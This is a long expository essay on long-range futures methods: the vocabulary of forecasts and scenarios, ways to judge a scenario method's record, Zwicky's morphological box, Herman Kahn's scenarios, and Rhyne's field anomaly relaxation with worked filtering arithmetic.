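# Scenario planning, field anomaly relaxation and technology roadmapping as ways of projecting long-range futures

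## What a scenario is and how its record can be judged

Scenario planning means describing several possible futures for a country, an industry or an organisation so that its leaders can prepare for more than one. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, trace it to military planning shortly after the Second World War. Herman Kahn and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, then applied it to public policy, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell made it popular in business in the 1970s. Researchers now distinguish at least 23 approaches.

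In some scenario methods, a small group writes a few stories about the future. In others, such as morphological analysis and field anomaly relaxation, planners make a table of the factors that might vary and strike out the combinations that make no sense. Technology roadmapping is a related method in which a company or an industry charts the products and research it will need, with dates. The work often looks ten to thirty years ahead. The people who pay for it reasonably want to know whether it is any good, and that depends partly on what kind of statement a scenario is.

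### Prediction, forecast, projection and scenario

In 1997 Geoff Coyle, the British management scientist who revived field anomaly relaxation, distinguished prediction from forecasting. Duczynski (2000) quotes the distinction in *A Practitioner's Experience of Using Field Anomaly Relaxation (FAR) to Craft Futures*, an account from Australia's special operations headquarters. For Coyle, prediction meant "telling beforehand", while a forecast "has a sense of general assessment of a likely course of events". Forecasting in his sense meant thinking systematically about an unknowable future to understand it well enough to intervene or protect oneself. By this definition, much scenario work is forecasting.

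Few other writers use the words this way. *Anticipating the Future* (2025), a guide to terminology, defines a forecast as a quantitative estimate made from past and current data using statistical models, as in a weather forecast. Climate scientists often treat "forecast" and "prediction" as synonyms. *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, says that a projection becomes a forecast or prediction when someone labels it "most likely". Duczynski notes that practitioners use the two words interchangeably.

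To check a record, it works best to define a forecast narrowly, as a statement of what someone expects to happen that is definite enough for others to score later. Coyle's "general assessment" is not definite enough to score.

"Projection" has a wide sense and a narrow one. The IPCC notes that in general usage it can mean any description of the future and the pathway leading to it, while in climate work it means an estimate from a model. Duczynski would reserve the word for trend lines extended from statistical data. A US government page, *Frequently Asked Questions*, contrasts climate predictions, which start from present conditions and run for months or a few years, with climate projections, which simulate the long term under various scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions. A projection in this narrow sense is conditional. If emissions take a course that the modellers did not assume, the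 projection has not failed, because its condition was not met. Russell Rhyne, who devised field anomaly relaxation, used the word in its wide sense for the futures that the method produced.

The word "scenario" has drawn the most complaints. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, traced the charge of "confusion" back through decades of articles, many of which then added another definition. They searched a library of texts going back to 1967 for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", found 405 passages and kept 77 usable definitions. In these, "future" appeared 85 times, "description" 28, "possible" 26 and "plausible" 19. They combined the most common terms into a single definition: a scenario is a possible and plausible story or narrative description of external conditions in the future, and it belongs to a set of scenarios that differ in important ways.

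Spaniol and Rowland concluded that scholars agree about what a scenario is far more than they say they do. The literature they reviewed came mainly from intuitive logics, the narrative school associated with Shell, which partly explains the agreement that a scenario must be a story. A planner who works from a table may have a scenario only one line long. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) allows for this because it accepts descriptions of a future state as well as of how things develop. Under a definition that fits both schools, a scenario describes one possible future, or a path to it, and planners offer it as one of a set, usually without a probability.

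### Exploratory and normative scenarios

*Scenario types and techniques* sorts scenarios by whether their user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a particular target. Studies of what will happen are close to forecasts. Kahn would not have called them scenarios, but the typology includes them because many practitioners count them as scenarios.

Exploratory scenarios deal with what can happen. They mostly concern drivers, the outside forces that shape the future and that the planner cannot control, such as a neighbour's politics or the price of oil. Normative scenarios start from a chosen future. GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the British government's science office, describes two tools of this sort. In backcasting, planners choose a preferred future and work out the steps that would lead to it. In roadmapping, they set out the stages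 that lead to a goal.

Exploratory and normative scenarios need to be judged differently once their date arrives. A set of exploratory scenarios is incomplete if it left out what happened. A normative scenario that never came true may still have described a workable route that nobody funded. Roadmaps are harder to judge because their dates are targets, but suppliers and investors may read them as forecasts. Anyone judging a roadmap fairly has to establish which of the two the people who drew it intended.

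### Plausible and probable

Most scenario planners call their scenarios plausible but decline to say how probable they are. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) offers a working definition of a plausible scenario as one with enough evidence behind it to be considered "occurrable". Any number of futures can meet that definition at once, including very unlikely ones. Probabilities, however, must add up to one over a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, so raising one means lowering another.

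Derbyshire and colleagues report that Shell's planners avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s because nobody could write the complete list. They add two reasons of their own. First, they cite the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that for matters such as the price of copper twenty years ahead there was "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatsoever". Second, a probability doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. In their example, a bettor knows two tennis players thoroughly and judges them evenly matched, but knows nothing about another pair. She might put the odds at 50 per cent for both matches, but would be wise to bet only on the players she knows.

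Other planners do use numbers, and they have to in cross-impact analysis, a family of methods for working out how events affect one another's chances. The 2014 paper *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* rejects a choice between the two ideas and proposes that planners combine them in more ways than the rival schools have allowed.

Declining to give probabilities makes a scenario's record harder to judge. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred different events a 70 per cent chance, about seventy of them should happen, and anyone can count how many did. Plausibility can't be checked by counting, because an event can be plausible and never happen, or happen after sensible people had dismissed it as absurd.

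### Why long horizons call for a set of futures

Most forecasting models carry past trends forward. Analysts can vary the assumptions to get high, medium and low results, but the model is still built on a fixed view of how the system works, and GO-Science warns that it becomes unreliable over the longer term as the world changes. Planners often draw the problem as a "cone of plausibility", in which a central line continues present trends and the space of possible futures around it widens with time.

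Long-range forecasting shows promise on some topics. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years, the last of which came due in 2022. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy fell faster over longer horizons on topics where expertise gave no advantage even at short range. The researchers concede that their samples were small and their measure of expertise crude. They also deliberately chose variables that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance.

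Planners usually need to get many things right at once. If a forecaster has a 60 per cent chance of being right about each of seven aspects of the future, and these chances are independent, the chance of being right about all seven is 0.6⁷, or just under 3 per cent. Small risks also add up over the years. Tetlock and colleagues note that an event with a 1 per cent chance each year has a 63.4 per cent chance of happening at least once in a century. With ten independent upheavals of that kind, the chance that twenty-five years will pass without any of them is about 8 per cent. A single forecast of the most likely future is therefore very likely to be wrong in some respect, and the planner cannot tell in advance which part will be wrong.

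Planners can describe a set of possible futures, but the set grows quickly. Some lay out the possibilities in a table called a sector/factor array. Each sector is a dimension of the future, such as the national economy, and each factor is a state that a sector can take, such as boom or recession. A configuration combines one factor from every sector. The number of configurations is the product of the numbers of factors, so seven sectors with five factors each give 5⁷, or 78,125 configurations. Reading them all at one minute each would take more than 160 eight-hour days.

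Planners in the narrative tradition reduce the number of possible futures by choosing two main uncertainties and writing four stories. Those who build arrays start with the whole table and remove configurations whose factors could not exist together. Duczynski began with seven sectors of three to five factors each, which made 14,400 configurations, and had 403 left after comparing the factors in pairs.

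### Three standards for judging a scenario method

One can judge a scenario method by its coverage, by the accuracy of any probabilities or dated claims, and by its effect on decisions. Coverage means that what happened lay within the set of futures described. The closest published scheme to this is in Hulme and Dessai (2008). *Predicting, deciding, learning* considers the British climate scenarios issued between 1991 and 2002, and distinguishes predictive success (the future turned out as envisaged), decision success (good decisions followed) and learning success (the scenarios engaged people and taught them something). Dividing predictive success into coverage and accuracy is useful because a set of scenarios without probabilities or dates can achieve coverage but can't be tested for accuracy.

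A document's accuracy can be judged only if it makes definite claims, and old documents contain few of them. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that a proper experiment takes ten years or more to yield a result, so researchers have to rely on past forecasts. Open Philanthropy found that many of these are worded too imprecisely to assess. Tetlock and colleagues apply a "clairvoyance test", which requires that a clairvoyant could answer a question without first asking what it means. They admit that some of their own questions failed it.

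Most planners say they want scenarios to influence decisions, but that influence is the hardest thing to demonstrate from the record. GO-Science expects futures work to produce new ideas and help people avoid bad ones, and accepts that proving the connection afterwards "will be hard". People who heed a warning may also prevent the event it described, which makes the warning look like a mistake. Experiments avoid some of these problems by comparing the judgements of people who have worked with scenarios with those of people who have not.

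A method can meet one of these standards and fail another. A company might write scenarios that include the next oil shock and never consult them. Another company might fail to foresee the shock but still learn from the exercise to keep some cash in reserve.

### Why broad coverage is cheap

A set of scenarios can easily cover the outcome if it excludes nothing. Derbyshire and colleagues imagine a mining company that asks how many electric cars buyers will purchase in five years' time and settles on extremes of 20 million and 100 million. If the planners are unsure of those figures, they can widen the range to make it more likely to contain the outcome. A range from zero upwards would always contain it, but would be no use to the company.

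The same goes for arrays. An array with nothing struck out covers every state that can be written in it, so a success is meaningful only in proportion to what the planners ruled out. The 403 configurations that Duczynski kept were 2.8 per cent of the original 14,400. If all were equally likely, a random draw of 403 would have about a 1 in 36 chance of including the one that came about. But they are not equally likely, because the world often changes little over a few years. Planners who kept only configurations resembling the present would therefore beat the random draw without any insight. A fair test also compares the method with the guess that nothing will change.

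It is hard to tell which futures a small set of scenarios rules out. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* reports that when the British government issued five scenarios for artificial intelligence, its chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, said that they were not predictions and that "the future may involve elements from all scenarios". That is sensible advice to a reader, but it makes the set nearly impossible to fault. Four scenarios built on two uncertainties are also hard to judge. They cover every outcome if they only have to match on whether each uncertainty is high or low, but all four are bound to be wrong if every detail of the plot has to match. Usually nobody has agreed beforehand how many details must match.

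### Three questions to ask of an old array

An array allows a stricter test, because its makers have written down what they considered possible and what they rejected. Some also draw a futures tree, a diagram that links the surviving configurations into branching paths from the present. Years later a checker can ask:

1. Could one write the actual state of the world in the array?
2. If so, had the planners struck it out?
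3. If it survived, did it lie on a path in the tree?

Suppose a port authority drew up an array in 2000 with sectors for trade, fuel prices and labour relations, and ruled out every configuration that combined booming trade with expensive fuel. If the port had both in 2007, along with calm labour relations, a checker could describe that state using the array but would find that the authority had ruled it out, so no path in the tree included it.

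Each kind of failure has a different cause. If the planners' factors cannot describe the actual state, the planners left out a factor or a whole sector, which careful filtering could not have fixed. If they ruled the state out, they wrongly judged two or more things incompatible, and their notes should show which. If they kept the state but placed it on no path, they misjudged how one situation could lead to another. Someone checking narrative scenarios can rarely trace a miss so precisely.

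The test still depends on judgement. Duczynski's factors for regional stability include "generally stable" and "localised unrest, discontent", and two people could reasonably put the same year under different headings. It would be safer to have several people code the actual state before they see which configurations the planners rejected. The question about paths also concerns order more than timing. Duczynski put no dates on the tree, so a future that arrived twenty years later than the planners had in mind would still count as a success. There are also few old arrays to test. Hines (2025), in *Methodologies in Futures Studies and Foresight*, remarks that field anomaly relaxation appears to have been used in practice only a few times.

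## Morphological analysis and Herman Kahn's scenarios, 1930s to 1960s

Scenario planners took their tables from morphological analysis and their narratives from Herman Kahn's work on nuclear strategy. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, began developing morphological analysis in the early 1930s as a general way of finding every possible solution to a problem. Kahn and other analysts at RAND began writing scenarios in the late 1950s to help officials think about nuclear war.

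### Zwicky's box

Ritchey (1998), in *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis*, quotes the five steps Zwicky set out in 1966. The analyst states the problem concisely, finds all the parameters that might matter to the solution, builds a table containing every potential solution, examines each solution against the purpose in hand, and puts the best into practice. Zwicky called the table a morphological box, and each of its cells holds one value from every parameter. Other planners call the parameters sectors and their values factors.

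For n parameters with v₁, v₂ and so on up to vₙ values, the product rule for counting configurations is

N = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

Ritchey's simplest example has five colours, five textures and three sizes, which make 75 cells. Zwicky sometimes used forty parameters or more. With only two values each, forty parameters give 2⁴⁰ configurations, more than a trillion.

The parameters should be independent, meaning the analyst can change one without changing another. A table with separate columns for an engine's weight and its mass would count the same difference twice.

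Zwicky also worked for the rocket maker Aerojet from 1943, and in 1947 he published a table of jet engines that run on chemical energy. Five of its parameters, in simplified wording, were:

| Parameter | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reacting material | carried on board; taken from the surroundings | 2 |
| Medium the engine moves through | vacuum; air; water; earth | 4 |
| State of the propellant | gas; liquid; solid | 3 |
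| Operation | continuous; intermittent | 2 |
| Ignition | self-igniting; needs igniting | 2 |

These five parameters give 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2, or 96 configurations. One is a spacecraft engine whose two liquids ignite on contact (on board, vacuum, liquid, continuous, self-igniting). Another is a ramjet, which takes oxygen from the air and continuously burns liquid fuel that needs igniting. Changing "continuous" to "intermittent" in the ramjet's configuration gives a pulse jet, the type of engine that powered Germany's V-1 flying bomb. Stranger configurations describe engines for boring through the ground. The full table had eleven parameters and 36,864 configurations.

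Some of these configurations cannot exist. For example, an engine that takes its reacting material from its surroundings cannot run in a vacuum. That pair of values is one of the eight possible pairings of source and medium, so excluding it removes 12 of the 96 configurations above and 4,608 of the full 36,864. One judgement about two values can therefore eliminate thousands of configurations without anyone having to check them individually.

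Zwicky valued the morphological box mainly as an aid to discovery. He crossed a list of ten forms of energy with itself to examine every conversion of one into another. Ritchey extends the idea to three stages with five forms of energy, which gives 125 possible chains (5 × 5 × 5). For example, a hydroelectric plant charging a battery converts kinetic energy to electrical and then chemical energy, and a petrol engine spinning a flywheel converts chemical energy to thermal and then kinetic energy. Working through the other chains means asking whether a machine could perform each one, including those that no engineer has had a reason to consider.

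Zwicky called this "totality research" and said it sought all the solutions to a problem without bias. That is true only of solutions that the chosen parameters can express. *The Power of Morphological Thinking* counts Zwicky's 1933 discovery of dark matter among the method's results, but attributes it to careful analysis of observations of a cluster of galaxies. An astronomer could do that analysis without a morphological box.

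### From inventing engines to forecasting them

Two books brought morphological analysis into technological forecasting. Erich Jantsch included it, with the jet-engine table, in *Technological Forecasting in Perspective* (1967), a survey of forecasting techniques written for the OECD. Robert Ayres, a consultant to Kahn's Hudson Institute, wrote a chapter on it in *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning* (1969).

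Ayres used the box to judge which inventions were likely to come next. He defined the "morphological distance" between two configurations as the number of parameters on which they differ. In the table above, a ramjet and a pulse jet are one step apart. A ramjet and the spacecraft engine are three steps apart, because they differ in source, medium and ignition. Ayres proposed that, other things being equal, a breakthrough in any given year is less likely the further it is from existing technology. An analyst could mark the cells that engineers had already filled and look for empty ones nearby.

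This gives a rough order of arrival but no dates, and it treats every step as equally hard. Changing a propellant from liquid to solid may take one year or thirty. The box itself has no time dimension. That hardly matters to an engineer choosing a design, but a planner needs to know whether a country could get from its present state to the one described in a cell, and what it would pass through on the way.

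Zwicky also left no agreed procedure for discarding impossible combinations. In his fourth step, the analyst examines every solution closely, which nobody can do by hand with tens of thousands of them. In engineering, physics often rules combinations out. A later table of power plants from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, has 20 combinations, and its compilers discarded eight because they would need a fluid to flow steadily against a pressure gradient. Planners have no such law for deciding whether a country can have both a weak government and a booming economy. Ritchey describes the routine comparison of values in pairs as a later extension of Zwicky's method, one that Ritchey's own agency went on to computerise.

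### Kahn's turn from calculation to scenarios

Kahn joined RAND in 1947 as a physicist and became an expert in Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a probability from many random trials. Fosbrook's (2017) archival history, *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, quotes his favourite illustration. It is easier to find the chance of winning a game of solitaire by playing a thousand games and counting the wins than by listing every possible shuffle and counting the winning ones, which for most games would take more than a lifetime even with a computer.

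Sampling works if the rules governing a problem are known, but Kahn came to think that military analysts often did not know them. In a 1957 RAND draft, Kahn and Irwin Mann separated "statistical uncertainty", which comes from random variation, from "real uncertainty", which comes from differing assumptions and aims. For instance, people disagree about how to weigh civilian lives against military ones, and running more trials cannot settle that. Kahn and Mann also warned against relying too heavily on idealised models, which they called "modelism". Kahn complained that analysts sometimes had to simplify a problem so much to calculate an answer that a sensible guess about the real problem would have been more useful.

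Kahn used scenarios in place of calculation in such cases. He defined them as attempts "to describe in more or less detail some hypothetical sequence of events", so they included time, which Zwicky's box did not. A scenario had to explain how a situation might come about step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. For example, a scenario in which riots in Berlin lead to war would need to show the points at which either government could have stopped it.

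Kahn became notorious for the war scenarios in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). According to Farsight's *The eccentric world of Herman Kahn*, they included casualty estimates and descriptions of how survivors would live and rebuild. In 1961 Kahn left RAND and helped found the Hudson Institute, a think tank in New York State that soon applied scenarios to economic and social questions as well.

In 1963 Kahn edited a report for the Pentagon's research agency, *A Paradigm for the 1965-1975 Strategic Debate*, by Allen, Gastil and colleagues. As Fosbrook recounts, analysts were to choose themes, such as political and military factors, and list possible developments under each. The political list for the 1970s included a population explosion, nuclear stalemate and frustrated expectations. These lists look like the start of a morphological box, but instead of going through the combinations, the analysts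 put together a few worlds that seemed important. They gave these worlds Greek letters, with Alpha for mostly peaceful and prosperous worlds and Beta for worlds under many structural stresses. The report did use the term "morphological", but for a way of building worlds in which the analyst starts with an environment and then looks for actors and situations to fit it.

### The surprise-free projection

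Kahn's best-known scenarios came out of the Commission on the Year 2000, a mostly academic group convened by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Kahn and his Hudson Institute colleague Anthony Wiener published an outline in "Toward the Year 2000", a 1967 issue of the academy's journal *Daedalus*, and a book, *The Year 2000*, later that year.

They began with a "multifold trend" of thirteen long-term tendencies in Western society, including the accumulation of scientific knowledge, rising affluence, urbanisation and a growing capacity for mass destruction. They then grouped the century's events into thirty-three-year periods to see how much had changed in each. Finally, they projected quantities such as population and national output, using statistics where they could. They selected extrapolations that fitted both the multifold trend and the expectations of the day to produce a "surprise-free"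 projection, which they defined as one that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility.

A surprise-free projection can allow for evidence that a trend will change, instead of simply extending it. Kahn and Wiener noted that a naive projection put world population in 2000 at about 7.2 billion, while theirs, which allowed for such evidence, was 6.4 billion. They also gave ranges for some projections. American national output was about $692 billion in 1965, and they thought it could be between just under $1,500 billion and nearly $4,000 billion by 2000, in 1965 dollars. The low figure assumes growth of a little over 2 per cent a year, and the high figure about 5 per cent.

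The article also listed a hundred technical innovations that its authors considered almost certain by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016) later scored some of them in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*.

Kahn and Wiener meant their surprise-free projection to be more likely than any other single scenario, but it was still very unlikely, and they did not expect it to happen in full. It left out invasion, revolution, famine, depression and a Chinese economy growing at 10 per cent a year. By their own account, such events had dominated the century so far, and hardly anyone in 1900 or 1933 would have predicted most of what followed. They wrote that it would be "very surprising" if thirty-three years passed without many political and technological surprises.

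They combined the likeliest predictions into a "Standard World" and wrote eight "canonical variations" on it:

- In two of them, the world is more integrated. One emphasises stability and the other development.
- In three, countries turn inward. Communism has weakened, or democratic morale has weakened while Communism keeps some energy, or Europe or Japan has become dynamic.
- In three, the world is in greater disarray, with much the same three variants.

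One can lay these out as a small array of three kinds of world order and five variants, which gives fifteen possible worlds. Kahn and Wiener wrote eight. They did not explain why, for example, an integrated world with a dynamic Europe was missing. Some of the seven missing worlds may make little sense, but a reader cannot tell whether they rejected them or never thought of them.

The eight worlds also have a lot in common. In all of them, the ten largest powers grow more or less as Kahn and Wiener projected, and the borders of long-established countries change little. Even the worlds in disarray have no large central war. Kahn and Wiener acknowledged that the variations stayed within or fairly close to the surprise-free projection, and that the real future would probably mix or alternate their themes. The set therefore covers a much narrower range of futures than its eight headings suggest.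 Kahn had generally opposed building worlds by extrapolation, because the interesting changes are often abrupt and affect several things at once, yet the Standard World and its variations depended on it.

### Kahn's claims and his critics

Kahn valued scenarios mostly for their effect on the people who use them. He thought they broke the habit of "carry-over thinking", in which planners who know that 1975 will differ from 1945 still plan as if it will not. He also said they forced analysts to deal with details and sequences that abstract reasoning lets them skip. Ayres similarly called scenarios an antidote to "concentrating exclusively on the forest and ignoring the trees". Kahn borrowed a further argument from the sociologist Robert Merton, who held that when writers set out their assumptions in an explicit framework, others can find the faults more easily.

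None of this requires a scenario to come true, and Kahn offered little evidence that his method worked. Large companies paid for his briefings, which shows that executives found them interesting. Fosbrook notes that in 1967 seven of Hudson's eleven contracts for the Office of Civil Defense produced work that was judged less useful than expected or in need of major revision. Those contracts covered Hudson's work in general, so they are only weak evidence against scenarios.

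Critics questioned why anyone should act on Kahn's scenarios. *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay in *Dissent*, objected that Kahn argued for endless spending on the grounds that anything can happen in war, but gave no reason to think any of his scenarios was likely. The social philosopher William Irwin Thompson argued that the Standard World taught business and political leaders to see the growth of corporations and machines as the only measure of progress. Fosbrook accepts this as a criticism of the Standard World taken alone, but points out that Kahn always presented it with its variations. *Toward the Year 2000*, a review of the book in Kirkus Reviews, found the predictions "often surprising but hardly breathtaking".

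Daedalus also printed doubts from the commission's own members. Fred Iklé argued that work on the future would remain dilettante without some way to tell good predictions from bad, and that checking whether they came true was not enough, because trivial predictions come true all the time. Roger Revelle recalled a 1935 projection that put the American population at 165 million in 1990. It assumed that the low birth rates of the 1930s would continue. According to Revelle, everybody accepted the number and ignored the assumption, and by 1965 the population was already 190 million. Readers could easily accept a surprise-free projection and ignore its assumptions in the same way.

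Kahn had given a general answer to such complaints in 1966. He wrote that a specific guess or context is often better than a deliberate blank, even if it later proves to have serious defects, because a blank tends to stop thought and research. This is a fair defence of scenarios as a way to start thinking, but it does not answer the objection in *Dissent*, because a government deciding how much to spend on shelters needs some idea of how likely the war is. Kahn, who had both described futures and recommended policies, came close to conceding the point at the commission, where he said that people who describe a future and get it wrong bear less responsibility than people who recommend a policy.

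### Every combination or a few stories

Later planners had to choose between the completeness of Zwicky's morphological box and the stories in Kahn's scenarios. Anyone filling in a morphological box has to consider combinations that seem odd or unwelcome, but each combination only lists conditions and doesn't explain how they arose. *The current state of scenario development* (2007) considers it a confusion to call every such alternative future a scenario, and would reserve the word for stories.

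A scenario can show causes, decisions and timing, and a minister can remember it. Its weakness is that its writers chose it from a very large number of others. They cannot draw a fair sample of futures, as Kahn's solitaire player could by shuffling the cards, so a handful of scenarios reflects what the writers found plausible or important at the time. Shell's planners, who learned the technique at Hudson's seminars, accepted that limit and put their effort into the scenarios. Russell Rhyne kept the whole morphological table, which he may or may not have taken from Zwicky, and looked for a way to strike out the impossible cells and join the rest into histories.

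## Field anomaly relaxation, from Rhyne's 1971 method to a worked case

Field anomaly relaxation (FAR) is a method for finding combinations of conditions that could make up a whole future society and linking those combinations into histories. Russell Rhyne, an American operations analyst, described it in a 1971 report for the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in California.

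### Rhyne and the Stanford Research Institute

Rhyne trained in aeronautical engineering at the California Institute of Technology and also took a doctorate in political science. According to Fosbrook, he worked at RAND in the mid-1950s and then at SRI from 1962 to 1968, where he studied counterinsurgency. A memorandum he wrote in 1965 on southern Thailand partly resembles his later method. He described the area's geography and the relations between its communities, then projected three ways the conflict there might worsen.

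Rhyne traced his interest in whole futures to the discovery that the Douglas Aircraft Company's ten-year plan combined plans that several divisions had based on mutually exclusive pictures of the world. Even if each division had planned well for the future it expected, no single future could have suited the whole plan.

SRI took up the method for a study of education. Cambell, Elgin and colleagues recall in *Changing Images of Man* that the US Office of Education founded two research centres in 1968, one of them at SRI, to investigate possible futures for American society and what they implied for education policy. Willis Harman, an engineer, directed the SRI centre. His group tried the Hudson Institute's Standard World and several forecasting techniques before hiring Rhyne, who by then worked for a consultancy in Santa Monica.

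Harman already believed that the values of industrial society caused many of its worst problems. According to Fosbrook, the first techniques the group tried had done little to confirm this.

### Field, anomaly and relaxation

The word "field" comes from Kurt Lewin, a German-born psychologist who held that the behaviour of a person or group depends on their total situation, made up of many interacting facts. For example, a pay cut might cause a strike in one factory and nothing in another, depending on what else was happening. Rhyne applied this idea to societies. He complained that engineers who tried to redesign social systems brought "atomistic approaches" from the physical sciences, working out one effect at a time. In FAR, the field is the whole area under study, such as a country or a region, with all the conditions that matter to the question.

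Lewin drew maps of situations that showed what bordered on what, without measured distances. Rhyne's 1971 report includes a map of this kind. daemon.be's *Field Anomaly Relaxation*, an online guide, suggests mapping each sector's factors so that similar ones are neighbours. On such a map, slow economic growth would lie closer to depression than a boom would. This helps planners later decide which conditions could follow which.

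An anomaly is a pair or larger group of factors that planners judge unable to exist together.

Relaxation is a technique engineers use when they cannot easily solve a problem directly. To find the temperature at each point of a metal plate with heated edges, an engineer can guess all the temperatures, replace each guess with the average of its neighbours, and repeat until the numbers settle. Planners using FAR also start with a field containing many combinations that don't fit together, and remove them until only consistent ones remain. The resemblance is loose, because the engineer's numbers approach a single answer that others can check, while FAR leaves many configurations and another group of planners might keep different ones.

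Fosbrook calls descriptions of the technique "vague and complicated" and doubts that its mathematical side validates the results. Rhyne conceded that some steps were "difficult to explain to others" but insisted that FAR was a practical, everyday tool.

Writers disagree about whether Rhyne also drew on Zwicky. The daemon.be guide and *Tools for choosing*, a daemon.be essay on using the method in cybersecurity, both name morphological analysis as one of FAR's sources. The futures scholar Joseph Voros, citing Rhyne, reports that FAR arose independently. Rhyne could have come across the idea, since Zwicky taught at the institute where Rhyne studied and Jantsch had included the jet-engine table in a well-known 1967 survey, but this doesn't show that he borrowed it. The daemon.be essay's history is not very reliable, since it also credits Zwicky with comparing parameters in pairs, which Ritchey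 describes as a later extension. Voros's version is more likely to be right because it rests on Rhyne's own account.

### The four steps

Rhyne refined the method in papers published between 1974 and 1998. Duczynski condenses these papers into four steps, and *Futures Map*, a chapter of a recent textbook on military planning, teaches much the same steps.

Planners first form a view of how the future might unfold, sometimes by writing short essays. This brings out what they already expect and gives them material for choosing sectors. *Futures Map* advises them to think at this stage about how the parts of the field relate to one another and to leave timing until later.

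In the second step, planners build the sector/factor array. Rhyne recommended six or seven sectors whose initials form a pronounceable acronym. Duczynski's seven, from political will to technology, spelled PREDICT. Planners number the factors in each sector, so that a short code such as P1R2E2D1I1C3T2 describes a whole future. The acronym helps them remember every sector when they discuss a code. The factors within a sector must be mutually exclusive and should together cover the realistic range.

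The third step has two filters. In the pairwise filter, planners check whether each pair of factors from different sectors could coexist. The daemon.be guide recommends keeping a pair if anyone can imagine a coherent world that contains both factors, however unlikely that world is. Striking out a pair eliminates every configuration that contains it.

In the whole-pattern check, planners read each surviving configuration and judge whether it makes sense as a complete world. They need this second filter because three factors can be compatible in pairs but impossible together. For example, a government can combine high spending with low taxes by borrowing, high spending with falling debt by taxing heavily, and low taxes with falling debt by spending little. Without some other source of income, it cannot have high spending, low taxes and falling debt all at once. Planners could check every group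 of three factors systematically, but an array of seven sectors with five factors each contains 4,375 such groups, so it is easier to read the surviving configurations.

In the fourth step, planners arrange the surviving configurations on a futures tree and explain how each one could turn into the next. A coherent configuration can still be left off the tree because nobody can think of a way to reach it.

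The daemon.be guide presents the four steps as a cycle to go through at least twice. Someone who finds a gap while drawing the tree may need to go back and add a sector, which means making new pair judgements.

### How much the pairwise filter removes

Seven sectors form 21 pairs (7 × 6 ÷ 2). With five factors in each sector, every pair of sectors has 25 pairs of factors, so planners make 525 judgements (21 × 25). At a minute each, these take just under nine hours, while reading all 78,125 configurations at the same rate would take more than 160 working days. *Tools for choosing*, which also introduces AI-assisted software for the method, gives the same count of 525.

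Each struck pair removes every configuration that contains both factors. The other five sectors have five choices each, so this removes 5⁵, or 3,125, configurations, which is 4 per cent of the total.

Two struck pairs usually remove less than 8 per cent, because some configurations contain both. To estimate the effect of many, suppose planners strike out each pair at random with probability q. Every configuration contains 21 pairs, one for each pair of sectors, and survives only if all 21 do. The expected surviving share is therefore

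(1 − q)²¹

For the array of 78,125 configurations, this gives:

| Share of pairs struck out | Number of pairs, out of 525 | Expected surviving share | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 21 | 42% | about 33,150 |
| 12% | 63 | 6.8% | about 5,330 |
| 20% | 105 | 0.92% | about 720 |
| 28% | 147 | 0.10% | about 79 |

Rhyne wrote in 1998 that the pairwise filter normally removes about 999 of every 1,000 configurations, and that the whole-pattern check removes about half of the rest. By the formula, planners would have to strike out roughly 28 per cent of pairs at random to match the pairwise figure. That would leave about 79 of the 78,125 configurations, and about 40 after the whole-pattern check, few enough to arrange on a tree.

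Real planners do not strike out pairs at random. Suppose a group considers anarchy impossible in its country and strikes out every pair that combines it with one of the 30 factors in the other sectors. The first five judgements, which pair anarchy with each state of the economy, already remove every configuration that contains anarchy, so the other 25 remove nothing more. All 30 together eliminate a fifth of the array, whereas 30 random judgements would be expected to eliminate about 71 per cent.

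People's reasons for striking out pairs are also related. A group that believes disorder ruins economies will strike out several pairs that combine unrest with prosperity, and some configurations will contain more than one of those pairs. The more the exclusions overlap in this way, the more configurations survive.

The filter is just as efficient at removing configurations that should have stayed. The configuration that the world eventually reaches also contains 21 pairs, all possible, and it survives only if planners accept every one. If they wrongly reject 2 per cent of possible pairs at random, its chance of surviving is 0.98²¹, or 65 per cent. For good coverage, planners should keep a pair when in doubt, even though that leaves them more configurations to read.

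### The Faustian tree and SRI's fifty histories

Rhyne judged societies on the tree by how open and how "Faustian" they were. Open societies were flexible, decentralised and tolerant of diversity, and closed ones were authoritarian, violent and bureaucratic. A Faustian society, named after the scholar of German legend who made a pact with the devil, has both the will and the power to manipulate the world. An efficient dictatorship would be closed and strongly Faustian, while a free country with a weak government might be open but unable to carry out any large plan.

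SRI's researchers drew a tree for each quality, running thirty years ahead, with solid lines for five main futures and dotted lines for secondary branches. The daemon.be guide explains the name differently, as a reference to a bargain in which every choice closes off others, and scores each configuration on how far it narrows the options. That is a different quality, since a society can lose its options through neglect without trying to control anything.

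SRI's array covered the economy, internal politics, science and technology, foreign relations and population. The factors for the American economy ranged from prosperous free enterprise through depression to communalism. Researchers coded trends on punched cards and used a mainframe to generate hundreds of futures. They discarded the inconsistent ones and wrote up five of the rest as scenarios. In "Violence Escalated", trust breaks down and the authorities rely more and more on force. Another extends the Hudson Institute's Standard World, with high growth and less pollution but continuing inequality. In a third, a large national effort to cut pollution and redistribute wealth ends domestic poverty.

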